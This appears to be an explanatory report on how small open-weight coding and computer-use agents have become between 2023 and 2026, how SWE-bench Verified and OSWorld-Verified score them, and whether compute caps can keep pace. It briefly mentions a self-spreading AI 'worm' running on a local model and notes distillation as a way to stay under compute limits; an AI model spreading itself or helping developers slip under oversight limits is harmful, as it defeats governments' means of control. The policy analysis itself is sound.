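# How small a working coding or computer-use agent can be: open-weight models from 2023 to 2026, and what the trend means for compute caps

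## Model size, training compute and the tests that define a working agent

A coding agent is a language model that writes or fixes software by issuing a command to a computer, reading the result and then issuing the next command. A computer-use agent works the same way but uses the screen, mouse and keyboard of an ordinary desktop. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and run them. The size a model needs to be to work as an agent has changed a great deal since 2023.

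*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could resolve 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. The best closed model resolved 1.96% of them. Two open models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), resolved 0.70% each. In April 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released an open-weight 27B model, and Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, reports a score of 77.2% on a 500-issue selection from the same collection. A model of that size fits on one consumer graphics card. *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) describes how Microsoft shrank Qwen3.8-27B, a successor with the same parameter count, to about 18 GB by storing each parameter in 4 bits, so that a card with 24 GB of memory can run it.

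The two scores exaggerate the change somewhat, but differences in testing explain only part of the rise from 0.7% to 77%. The 2023 models read some files that a search program had picked out and wrote one set of edits, without working in a loop or running anything. The 500-issue selection also leaves out unfair and impossible issues. Leaving them out can double a score. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full collection and 33.2% on the selection, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Alibaba Cloud also ran its own test, with room for 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while a 24 GB card has room for about 64,000.

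### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness or scaffold, sends it the task, carries out the commands it writes and returns their output.

One bug from OpenAI's account of the benchmark is short enough to follow from start to finish. A user of sympy, a Python library for algebra, reports that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", because the code reads a variable named kern before anything has given it a value. The AI developer Anthropic has described the order in which its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model typically worked on such tasks. Applied to this bug, it runs as follows:

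1. The harness sends the model the user's report, along with access to a copy of the sympy code from just before the real fix. The model replies with a command to list the folders.
2. The harness runs the command and returns the listing. The model opens the file that contains kernS.
3. The model writes a small script that calls kernS on the reported input, and runs it. The script crashes with the reported error, so the model now has a way to check a repair.
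4. The model edits the function so that kern has a value by the time the code reads it.
5. The model runs the script again. This time it returns an expression and not an error.
6. The model declares the task finished, and the harness hands the edited code over for scoring.

Anthropic's example took 12 steps. Other tasks took more than 100, and in some the model kept trying until it filled its context window, the most text it can take in at once. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every observation, piece of reasoning and action.

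A harness can be very simple. mini-swe-agent's *Nano SWE Agent*, from the team behind SWE-bench, has an agent of only about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model only the command line as a tool and appends each step to a single message history. The official SWE-bench site uses this harness for every model in one of its rankings, so that differences in score reflect the models rather than their harnesses.

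A computer-use agent works in the same loop, with different inputs and actions. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model receives a screenshot, sometimes with a text description of the windows and buttons, and replies with a line of code, such as a click at given coordinates. The harness performs the click and sends back the new screen. Three special actions let the model wait, declare the task done or declare it impossible.

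### Parameters, active parameters and training compute

A dense model, such as Qwen3.6-27B, uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its layers into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters the model uses for a given token are its active parameters. The name 35B-A3B means 35 billion parameters in total, of which 3 billion are active.

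A mixture-of-experts model should be described by both its total and its active parameters. Total parameters determine how much memory it needs, because any expert may be used for the next token and so all of them must be loaded. Active parameters determine the arithmetic per token, which accounts for much of the running speed and nearly all of the training compute. A 35B-A3B model therefore needs more memory than a dense 27B model but only about a ninth of the arithmetic per token. Calling it just "a 3B model" or "a 35B model" would mislead readers about either the memory needed to run it or the compute used to train it.

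Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. The usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. The estimate leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, but it is close enough for comparisons between models.

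Training a dense 27B model on 10 trillion tokens, a round figure chosen for illustration, would take C = 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²), or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A 35B-A3B model would take 1.8 × 10²³ on the same data. Alibaba Cloud compared its 27B release with the older and much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which scored 76.2% on the same 500 issues. With 17 billion active parameters, the older model would take 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 10 trillion tokens. The 27B model would therefore take about 60% more compute to train, despite having about a fifteenth of the total parameters. A smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train, and a law that limits compute applies only to training compute, not to model size.

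Training has two main stages. In pre-training, usually much the larger, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of general text, and often images. Post-training is everything after that, and for agents it is mostly practice at agent tasks. The model may imitate recorded trajectories (supervised fine-tuning), or it may make its own attempts and receive a reward when an automatic check passes (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The two open models of 2023 were early, crude products of post-training. Jimenez and colleagues trained existing code models on about 10,000 pairs of issues and human-written fixes, with no trajectories. By February 2026, the company Together AI had fine-tuned Qwen-3 32B on trajectories that had passed their tests. *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) reports that the resulting model scored 59.4% on the 500 issues, 23.0% above the starting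 model, with no change in size. The formula covers the compute used for imitation, but reinforcement learning also takes compute to generate the attempts, at roughly two operations per active parameter for each token.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a fix

Jimenez and colleagues built their collection from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept a change only if the maintainers had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue and it altered the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after the change, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing.

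This guarantees that a solution exists, but not that the issue text gives enough information to find it. In one case that OpenAI describes, the hidden test required a warning message with an exact wording that appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI therefore hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one, and discarded any task in which at least one of them saw a serious flaw. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

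To score an attempt, the evaluators apply the agent's edits and run two groups of tests that the agent never saw. The attempt gets credit only if every test passes. The first group contains tests that failed before the human fix; for the sympy bug, one of them checks that kernS returns the right expression for the reported input. The second group contains tests that passed both before and after that fix, to catch edits that break something else.

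The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real but small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the developers who screened the tasks judged that 39% would take under 15 minutes to fix and another 52% under an hour. Nearly half come from the web framework Django. Brand and Denain estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks are faulty, so even a perfect agent might score below 95%. They also consider the risk of contamination high, because the issues and their fixes have been public for years and models have very probably been trained on them. A high score is good evidence that a model can make small repairs in well-known Python code, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on a private codebase it wasn't trained on.

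### How OSWorld-Verified scores a desktop task

OSWorld has 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop with ordinary programs, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, an email client and the image editor GIMP. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours writing them. Each task starts on a virtual machine with the right files in place and often a program already open. In a typical task, an image is open in GIMP and the agent must fill the background layer with green without changing the object layer, which takes about six actions.

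When the agent stops, a script written for that task checks the final state of the machine, such as the saved file, the browser's cookies or the settings. The steps the agent took do not affect the score. Some scripts give partial credit, so an OSWorld percentage is an average score, not the share of tasks completed. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent earns the point on those by declaring them impossible.

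Xie and colleagues also had computer science students attempt every task, without seeing the tasks or the software beforehand. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. The best model at the time completed 12.24%.

Websites used in the tasks have since changed their layouts or begun to block automated visitors, and some scripts rejected correct answers. In July 2025 the benchmark's makers, a group at the University of Hong Kong, published a repaired version. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports more than 300 fixes. The group normally runs each agent itself for the official ranking. The human figure dates from before the repairs, and people would probably do somewhat better on the repaired tasks.

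The research group Epoch AI reviewed each OSWorld task and found serious errors in about 10%. It also found that about 15% need only the command line, and that short scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%, so a model that writes good code can score well without being especially good at using a mouse. The instructions for about a tenth of the tasks continued to change after July 2025. Comparisons between scores a year apart are therefore less reliable on OSWorld-Verified than on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are fixed. Most evaluators also leave out eight OSWorld tasks that need a Google account and run the other 361.

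### The lines that count as working

The thresholds below define what counts as a "working" agent here. All of them refer to pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt.

| Test | Line | A result near the line |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20% | GPT-4o in an early harness: 23% (Brand and Denain) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40% | The best score before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49%: 45% (Anthropic) |
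| SWE-bench Verified | 60% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 62.3% (Brand and Denain) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | Gemini 3 Pro in the 100-line harness: 74% (mini-swe-agent) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 25% | The weaker specialised models of July 2025 (XLANG Lab) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 40% | The best specialised model of July 2025: 40.0% (XLANG Lab) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 72% | Students on the original tasks: 72.4% (Xie and colleagues) |

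The thresholds are conventions, and a model that scores 40% is not meaningfully different from one that scores 39%. Models can also score well above 72%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking, lists a large closed model, Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%. Using several thresholds is better than using one because the model size needed to reach 20% may have changed over time quite differently from the size needed to reach 70%. With 500 tasks, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so passing a threshold by one point could be due to chance.

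Allowing only one attempt matters most for small models, because running them many times takes little compute. *SWE-Lego*, which fine-tuned an 8B model on trajectories, reports 42.2% for one attempt. Its higher score of 49.6% is for a system in which a second model picks the best of 16 attempts. The harness can change a score just as much. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o scored 23% in one harness and 33.2% in another. Part of a gap like that can come from harnesses that internally draft several fixes and keep one.

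### What a compute cap is

A compute cap is a legal limit on the compute used to train any one model. The rationale is that the most capable models have needed the most compute, and that very large training runs take place in large data centres, which a government can find and inspect. A cap would then also limit capability, and would be easier to enforce than a rule limiting what a model can do.

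Whether that holds for agents depends on how much compute a working agent needs. The competence floor for a given line is the least training compute with which a model can reach that line at a given date. A floor for size can be defined the same way. A cap prevents agents of that standard only if it lies below the compute floor. For example, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would forbid the dense 27B model of the worked case, which takes 1.6 × 10²⁴, but would easily allow the 35B-A3B model trained on the same data. If the 35B-A3B model clears the 60% line, the cap has not prevented a 60% agent. Lawmakers can set the cap once if the floor stays put, but if it falls they have to keep lowering the cap, and the training runs they need to catch become smaller, more numerous and harder to find.

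A cap on training compute doesn't restrict models that already exist. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, the remaining obstacle is the hardware needed to run it, which depends on the model's size. For a 27B model, that hardware is a graphics card.

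## Four views on whether the minimum is fixed or falling

Writers on compute limits broadly agree that the training compute needed for a given task falls over time. They disagree about how far it has fallen, whether model size fell with it, and whether a cap could still stop the agents that matter most. Most write about AI capabilities in general or about the largest models of their day. Few discuss coding or computer-use agents, so the arguments apply to these agents only by extension.

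### A fixed cap is overtaken sooner or later

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat AI training as two conversions. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and operations buy performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms in use:

b = H(i)

p = A(b)

Here i is the money invested, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is the model's performance on a direct measure, such as its error in predicting text. H and A both yield more each year because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment produces better models over time, which also helps the biggest spenders.

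A compute cap limits training compute. Cheaper hardware lets more developers train up to the cap, but it doesn't change what a model at the cap can do. Only better algorithms do that, which lowers the competence floor. Falling training costs can therefore make the threat to a cap look larger than it is. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but part of that saving came from cheaper hardware.

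They illustrate the two effects with a hypothetical "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. At first, nobody can afford to train such a model. Then the largest investors can, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals. A compute cap set just below what Capability X requires would work until a training run at the cap could reach the required performance. If algorithms keep improving without limit, every fixed cap eventually fails this way, and a lower cap only delays the failure.

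Pilz and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they discuss a pause in AI development. In a long pause, they write, the access effect would gradually let more developers build the dangerous models. Preventing that might take global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even then full control might be out of reach. But their model gives only the direction of change, since they say their curves are conceptual and make no claim about slopes. They also assume at first that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They later drop this assumption and note that a company that publishes a model's parameters spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly, which is how open-weight agents spread.

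Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, attacks fixed numbers more directly. Her targets are the American and European rules that used a compute threshold to pick out models for extra scrutiny, not caps that forbid training. She argues that the relationship between compute and performance changes too fast for any fixed number to stay meaningful:

- Cleaner data reduces the amount of training a model needs.
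- Instruction tuning, tools, longer context windows and training on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model add a lot of ability for few extra training operations.
- A model can also do better by reasoning at length or by generating several answers and keeping the best, and none of that counts as training.
- A new architecture could change the relationship altogether.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can choose the right number. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, have held up only for predicting how well a model continues a text. They are much less useful for predicting which practical abilities it will gain.

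Her best-known evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. But these examples compare model size, while her conclusion is about compute, and a smaller model does not necessarily use less compute.

Hooker points out that the rules don't say how to treat agents that use tools or interact with one another, although such systems outperform a single model on its own. She also mentions that code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. For coding agents, that predictability weakens her own case, because a regulator may be able to forecast coding ability better than most other abilities.

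Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, extends her argument from regulation to the industry's strategy of building ever larger models. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, takes that essay as a sign that brute-force scaling may be ending. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft assumes that progress comes from bigger pre-training runs, and that recent events have undermined that assumption.

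Pilz and colleagues' access effect describes a steady decline, which a government could in principle plan for. But Hooker describes a relationship that is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", where the next drop could be sudden. Both accounts are reasons not to keep a cap fixed, and Hooker's is also a reason not to lower it on a set schedule.

### Size fell, but training compute fell much less

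No single author defends this view as a whole. The closest source is Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), which covers the leading commercial models and mentions neither agents nor caps. Erdil used prices and running speeds to estimate that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, against 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of two. Most of his explanations for the shrinkage involve reallocating compute rather than using less of it.

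One of them is the cost of running a model. Until early 2023, developers tried to reach a given level of ability with as little training compute as possible. Then demand rose sharply, and running the models became a large part of the total cost. Developers could now save money by training a smaller model for longer than would minimize training compute, because each later use costs less. Under the formula C = 6 × N × D, a developer who cuts the parameters tenfold and trains on ten times as many tokens uses the same amount of training compute. Erdil's example is the step from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, in which training compute grew and size stayed the same.

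Another reason models shrank is that advice on how to size them changed. The influential 2020 Kaplan study of scaling laws recommended many parameters for each token of training data, but the 2022 Chinchilla study recommended far fewer. Developers who followed Chinchilla built smaller models and trained them on more text. Erdil calls this a one-time effect, so it can't keep making models smaller.

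Erdil also points to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to match a larger one, for example on text the larger one generated. He thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both made this way. Generating the text takes compute too, but the usual formula leaves it out because D is only the number of training tokens.

The strongest case for a cap on these grounds is that small agents are capable because developers train them for a long time and use larger models to teach them. A cap low enough to cover those long training runs would directly restrict many small models, and even a cap that covered only the larger models would cut off the supply of better small ones. On this argument, small size would be a poor guide to how hard agents are to control.

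Hooker draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact about teachers. A student needs less training because of its teacher, and the teacher's compute is not counted in the student's total, so the student falls below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways to stay below a limit. I think the two arguments are compatible, and which one applies depends on the timing of the law.

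A compute cap imposed before the teacher models exist prevents both them and the students that would be trained from them. Once the teachers exist, developers can keep using them under a cap to train students up to the teachers' own level of ability.

### Small models catch up only with earlier tasks

Heim co-wrote both the paper that describes the access effect and a defence of compute thresholds. The two positions are compatible because of the performance effect. By the time individuals can train a model with Capability X, the largest investors can train much more capable ones. They have also raised their budgets faster than anyone else, which widens the gap. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the largest investors' models, so a government that watches the biggest training runs has some time to prepare before those capabilities spread.

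Heim and Koessler (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024) base their case for regulation on the same reasoning. More compute tends to reduce error in predicting text, which tends to make models more capable, which tends to make them riskier. These links are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". But developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and developers can't reduce it without making the model worse, as long as the algorithms stay the same. Heim and Koessler find no other measure with all these properties. They reply to Hooker that her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They argue that a threshold should be an initial filter, after which tests of the model itself decide what the developer must do.

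Part of this dispute is over how to interpret one estimate. Both papers cite research estimating that improvements made after pre-training yield gains of roughly 5 to 20 times. Hooker takes this as proof that measuring training compute leaves out much of the risk. Heim and Koessler treat the gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggest that regulators could leave a safety margin of about tenfold. They don't expect such improvements to let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pre-training, partly because some of the improvements work better on larger models. A 20-fold gain would still exceed a tenfold margin.

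The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that reasoning training took OpenAI's models from 48% to 77% on a hard science test with little extra compute, and argues that such training probably now improves models more per operation than pre-training does. But this gain came on top of a large model, so it doesn't show a small model overtaking a big one. Heim has continued to stress access to compute. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that were unusually efficient to train, Heim and Huang's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* acknowledged the gains but called it premature to say that American chip restrictions had failed, since the real ones dated only from October 2023.

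Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet seen in existing models.

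On this view, a small model's rising benchmark score is weak evidence that it is closing the gap with the leading models. Pilz and colleagues explain that when a task has a performance ceiling, the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up. This happened with recognising handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99% by the early 2000s. SWE-bench Verified also has a ceiling, because some of its tasks are faulty. Two agents can both score near the top and still differ greatly on longer or less familiar work.

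However, some harms may not depend on who is ahead, because a model that can do an inherently dangerous task is dangerous even when better models exist. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, is one of the few to raise this about agents specifically. He mentions many reports that recent open-weight models, in a suitable harness, are useful coding agents on modest consumer hardware and approach the usefulness of the leading closed models of late 2025. He also mentions a recent AI "worm", a self-spreading program that apparently runs on a rather mediocre local model inside a sophisticated harness.

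Pilz and colleagues offer a partial answer. Leading developers could use their better models for defence, for example by finding security flaws before weaker models exploit them. They accept that this may fail where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology. A cap on training compute would make defence harder still, because the largest investors could no longer outspend the rest, and cheaper hardware would gradually let everyone else reach the cap.

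That is one reason to be careful about citing Heim and Koessler in support of a cap. They defend using compute as a filter that triggers inspection, and they say that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says more bluntly that compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead, but a cap uses a compute threshold to define those conditions.

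### A cap can hold if governments keep lowering it

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) accepts nearly everything in the case against fixed caps but still favours a cap. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe or help develop ones that could, not with ordinary bug-fixing agents. His plan comes from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, states would ban training runs above a certain size, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient and check one another's compliance.

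According to Barnett, better algorithms weaken a compute cap in two ways. First, developers can train dangerous models with less compute than the cap allows, so governments must lower it. Second, they can train these models on small groups of chips that nobody monitors, so inspectors must also track smaller and smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring has to grow, or be large from the start.

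The draft treaty leaves a margin to allow for the delay in lowering the cap. It sets the cap below the level its authors think dangerous, partly as a buffer against better algorithms, and sets a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models. If the cap starts at a tenth of the compute needed for a dangerous model, and that requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the margin is gone after log 10 / log r years. Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60, which means a tenfold margin would last between about seven months and two years.

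This is why the plan includes limits on research, which are probably its most contentious part. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. It based this on how many past innovations researchers could have developed under caps of various sizes. Barnett expects some research restrictions to be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. He suggests tracking the relatively small number of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, but admits that this would work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

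Barnett says limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. They would also fail, perhaps sooner, if someone released the parameters of such a model and it was small enough to run on chips that nobody monitors. He thinks a dangerous model would very likely be that small.

A regulator could face good arguments for raising a compute threshold as well as for lowering it. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms and cheaper hardware bring more small companies and academics within reach of any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, compared with only a handful in 2024. Heim and Koessler add that the pace of algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold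 needs to fall, since society may get better at coping with a given capability.

As a remedy, Hooker proposes a "dynamic threshold", under which inspectors would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on several measures of risk. Unlike a falling cap, this threshold would rise as the leading models improve. It would focus inspection on the right models, but a small agent that was among the best two years ago would no longer be examined, despite being just as capable as before.

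### The questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence on small agents can settle some of it:

1. **How small have working coding agents become?** The access effect predicts that the minimum size falls for demanding scores as well as easy ones. If it has fallen only for the easy ones, small models may just be catching up with earlier tasks.
2. **Has the same happened with computer use?** A fall in coding alone could reflect the unusual amount of public code and automatic tests, and not a general trend.
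3. **What made the small models work?** Heim and Koessler expect training after pre-training to bring limited gains. If it turned models that could barely act as agents into good ones, their safety margin is too thin.
4. **Did training compute fall along with size?** Hooker's upsets count against a cap only if the small winners also took less compute to train.
5. **How much do small agents owe to larger models?** If they depend on teachers above the cap, a cap could slow them down. If they can learn from their own attempts, or from teachers that are already public, it could not.
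6. **What can small agents still not do?** The case for watching the largest training runs depends on a gap in ability that matters for safety and doesn't close within a year or two.
7. **Can a cap fall as fast as the compute that agents need?** Barnett's plan requires governments to revise the number in time, find ever smaller clusters of chips, and act before a dangerous model is public.

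## How small coding agents became

In October 2023, no model came near 20% on SWE-bench. By the end of 2026, a 4B model had passed 40% in a single attempt, a model of about 20B had reached 60%, and several of about 27B had passed 70%. The size needed for 70% has hardly changed since a 27B model reached that score in February 2026, although scores at that size have kept rising.

### Four billion parameters, from 4% to 43%

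The two open models of 2023, both called SWE-Llama, were fine-tuned from code models that could not do the task. Jimenez and colleagues found that the original models answered with placeholders or unrelated code. The fine-tuned models could write edits, but they performed poorly on long inputs. The 7B model resolved 0.70% of the issues when it received up to 13,000 tokens of code, 0.31% with 27,000 and none with 50,000. The search program that picked the files also missed every file that needed editing in almost half the cases at the 27,000-token limit. When the researchers supplied exactly the files that the human fix had changed, the 13B model came close to Claude 2, the best closed model in the study. It resolved 91 of the 2,294 issues (4.0%), and Claude 2 resolved 110 (4.8%).

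Those figures are for the full collection, and the 20% to 70% lines are for the easier SWE-bench Verified. No exact conversion exists, but even if the 2023 scores doubled on Verified, as GPT-4o's did, all of them would be below 10%.

Two years later, small models had started to work. According to Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, the open models that did well at this kind of task were in the 30B range, so most research on them needed several expensive processors. To make models that a researcher could train further on a single processor, he fine-tuned a 1.7B and a 4B model on trajectories from a 30B model. He tested them in the SWE-bench team's minimal harness, which offers only a command line. The 4B model scored 26.8%. The general-purpose 4B model he started from scored 4.0% in the same harness, and SWE-agent-LM, an older 7B agent model, scored 15.2%.

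Olmedo's 1.7B model scored 18.6%, short of the 20% line by less than the margin of error (about 3.4 points at that level). Given 100 attempts at each task, it solved 50.4% of the tasks at least once. This is weak evidence of how well the model works alone, because someone or something would still have to identify a successful attempt.

In February 2026, Together AI's fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 43.0%, much higher than Olmedo's model of the same size. Some of the gain may come from the harness, since Together AI used OpenHands, which adds a file-editing tool to the command line. Together AI's 32B model scored 59.4%, so eight times the parameters added 16 points. This is about the cleanest available measure of the effect of size, because the developer, the training data and the test were the same for both models.

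Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, trained models from scratch only on recordings of coding agents at work. The smallest has 22.8 million parameters, or 56.3 million including the table that converts tokens into numbers, and it solved 3 of 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One task was to fix a function in the Python library xarray that returned a direct reference to a dataset's attributes instead of a copy. The issue description included a suggestion to make the copy, and the model fixed the bug in 25 tool calls.

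A 905-million-parameter model trained the same way solved 34 of the 91 tasks. These tasks are easy by the benchmark's standards, since Chai kept only those that at least three earlier small models had solved. The 34 tasks are 6.8% of the full 500, so the result does not show that a model this size can pass the 20% line. Still, a model can occasionally fix a real bug with far fewer parameters than anyone had reason to expect in 2023.

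### Larger models reach 60%, then 70%

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model with about 20 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, and published a score of 60.7%. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) compares gpt-oss-20b with other models that run on a home computer. Mistral's Devstral Small 2, a dense 24B model, had a published score of 68.0% in December 2025. Qwen3.5-27B followed in February 2026 with 72.4%.

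Alibaba's next release at that size, Qwen3.6-27B, came out on 22 April and scored 77.2%, a point above the company's 397B model. A one-point difference on 500 tasks is too small to mean much by itself, but Alibaba Cloud also reports higher scores for the smaller model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks (59.3% against 52.5%), and on SkillsBench (48.2% against 30.0%).

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August. Its score on SWE-bench Verified was 77.8%, practically the same as in April.

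The model with the fewest total parameters to score above 70% is now Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released on 20 November 2026. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion parameters, 3.4 billion of them active. It is also "looped", with half of its 24 layers processing each token three times. This adds computation per token without adding parameters. Counting the repeats, each token takes as much computation as in an unlooped model with 5.4 billion active parameters, so compute estimates should use 5.4 billion rather than 3.4 billion.

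KIberblick's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives the model's score as 79.2% and Qwen3.8-27B's as 77.8%, and notes that both figures come from Thinking Machines. Some outside evidence suggests that the two are about equally capable. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports the same score for both on the testing company's general index, where Inkling used about a fifth as many active parameters as Qwen but wrote about 38% more text.

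The table lists the smallest open-weight model with a published single-attempt score above each threshold. The 70% threshold has extra rows because the smallest model depends on which parameters one counts.

| Line | Model | Date | Total | Active | Score | Harness | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | mini-coder 4B | Sep 2025 | 4B | 4B | 26.8% | SWE-bench team's, command line only | Olmedo, its developer |
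| 40% | CoderForge-Preview-4B | Feb 2026 | 4B | 4B | 43.0% | OpenHands | Together AI, its developer |
| 60% | gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 20B | 3.6B | 60.7%; 60.4% in a rerun | OpenAI's own; one built for the model | OpenAI; Mavrin |
| 70%, early 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | Feb 2026 | 27B | 27B | 72.4% | Alibaba's own | Alibaba |
| 70%, fewest active | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Apr 2026 | 35B | 3B | 73.4% | Alibaba's own | Alibaba Cloud |
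| 70%, fewest in total | Inkling 2 Mini | Nov 2026 | 26.4B | 3.4B (5.4B with loops) | 79.2% | Thinking Machines' setup | Thinking Machines |

Each size is an upper limit on the true minimum, since the table includes only models that someone has tested. For the 40% row, Together AI announced the release of its training data, but not of the 4B model itself. This matters little in practice, because anyone can download the data and the original Qwen3-4B and repeat the training. SWE-Lego's 8B, which scores 42.2%, is available as a finished model.

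Qwen3-Coder-Next, which Alibaba designed for coding agents, had already scored 70.6% early in 2026 with only 3 billion active parameters. But it has 80 billion parameters in total, so it needs more than twice the memory of the 35B-A3B model that later beat it.

Among models that score above 60%, scores have mostly risen since late 2025 while sizes have stayed about the same. The best published score for a model of 24B to 27B rose from 68% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, while no smaller model passed 70%. This may reflect demand more than any technical limit. Alibaba Cloud says 27B was the size its users had asked for most, and developers have less reason to shrink a model that already fits on a home graphics card. A developer who set out to build the smallest possible agent that scores 70% might well get below 24B.

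### What 4-bit storage does

Developers usually publish a model with each parameter stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. A 27B model then takes 27 × 2 = 54 GB, too much for any consumer graphics card. The programmer Simon Willison noted in April 2026 that Qwen3.6-27B was a 55.6 GB download, and that the 397B model it had overtaken was 807 GB.

Four-bit storage, a form of quantization, rounds the parameters to fewer possible values. Four bits can represent only 16 different numbers, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. For example, in a block where the largest parameter is 0.70 and the scale is 0.10, the software stores a parameter of 0.23 as the whole number 2 and reads it back as 2 × 0.10, or 0.20. The model still has 27 billion parameters, but their values are less precise.

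At half a byte each, 27 billion parameters would take 13.5 GB. The real files are larger because they also hold the scales and usually store some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The version of Qwen3.6-27B that Willison ran was 16.8 GB, and Microsoft's version of Qwen3.8-27B is about 18 GB.

An agent also needs memory for the text it is working on, and Mavrin warns that a model that "fits" on a card may leave too little room for it. OpenAI advertised gpt-oss-20b as needing only 16 GB, but Mavrin found that too little for agent work, where the text often exceeds 128,000 tokens. The 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B can handle about 64,000 tokens on a 24 GB card, and Meswani reports that a longer context needs 32 GB or more.

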